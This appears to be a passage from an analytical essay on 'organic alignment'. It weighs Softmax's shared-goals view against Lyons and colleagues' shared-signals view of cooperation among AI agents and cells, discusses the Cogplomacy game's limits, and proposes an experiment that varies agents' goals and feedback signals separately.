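The game's scoring and the players' anonymity limit what it can show about organic alignment. A player wins outright with 18 of the 34 supply centres, and otherwise scores according to its share of them. Once every centre has an owner, one player can gain only what another loses, so the seven players have no common goal to discover. Players also can't recognise one another from one game to the next, so betraying someone doesn't damage a player's reputation in later games. Agarwal counts reputation among the constraints that would keep AI agents cooperative.

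The players in *Cogplomacy* also differ from Shear's learning agents. Each player is essentially a prompt given to Claude. People, or their coding agents, can read the results and improve the prompt. Much of the learning therefore happens outside the group that is supposed to become a whole.

Researchers can use these environments to study organic alignment, but designs and rankings aren't evidence that it works. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists eight pieces up to October 2026, including an essay on where trust in AI systems comes from and a survey of approaches to alignment. None of the titles or descriptions mentions an experiment in which agents learned to adopt a group's goal. Such a result would strengthen Softmax's case more than another example from biology.

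### Shared goals or shared signals

Softmax bases alignment on shared fundamental goals, whereas Lyons and colleagues say that matching values is irrelevant and that agents need channels that make each agent's problems a problem for the others. The disagreement is surprising because both draw on the same biology. Levin is one of Lyons' co-authors, and Softmax has listed him among its collaborators.

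Softmax can attribute the cooperation of cells in a healthy body to a common goal, and Lyons and colleagues can attribute it to the signals the cells exchange. We can't tell which explanation is right by studying a healthy body, because its cells have nearly the same genes, since they descend from one egg, and also signal to each other all the time.

Some tadpole tumours grew while still connected to the body, and pigment cells with undamaged DNA became invasive when distant tissue sent them the wrong signal. So neither connections nor undamaged DNA is enough by itself to prevent these failures.

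This counts against the strongest form of each proposal, but it doesn't confirm that the cells share a goal. They share a set of inherited response rules. To call these rules a fundamental goal, Softmax would need a way to identify the goal other than observing that the rules usually benefit the body. Lyons and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because a signal's effect depends on the rules by which cells respond to it.

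AI agents allow a cleaner test, since experimenters can change goals and signals separately. They could give the agents in some teams a common objective and those in other teams conflicting ones, then give half the teams of each kind a reliable measure of how much trouble their actions cause for others. On Softmax's view, agents with conflicting fundamental goals will not stay aligned, however good the measure is. If Lyons and colleagues are right, the measure should matter much more than the objectives, provided the agents can't ignore it.

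Existing experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task. The sepsis teams failed even though their agents had no conflicting goals, but learning the group's priorities was enough for some of Paliskara and colleagues' agents to manage a merge queue. An engineer choosing between the two proposals would learn more from such trials than from asking what goals a liver cell has.
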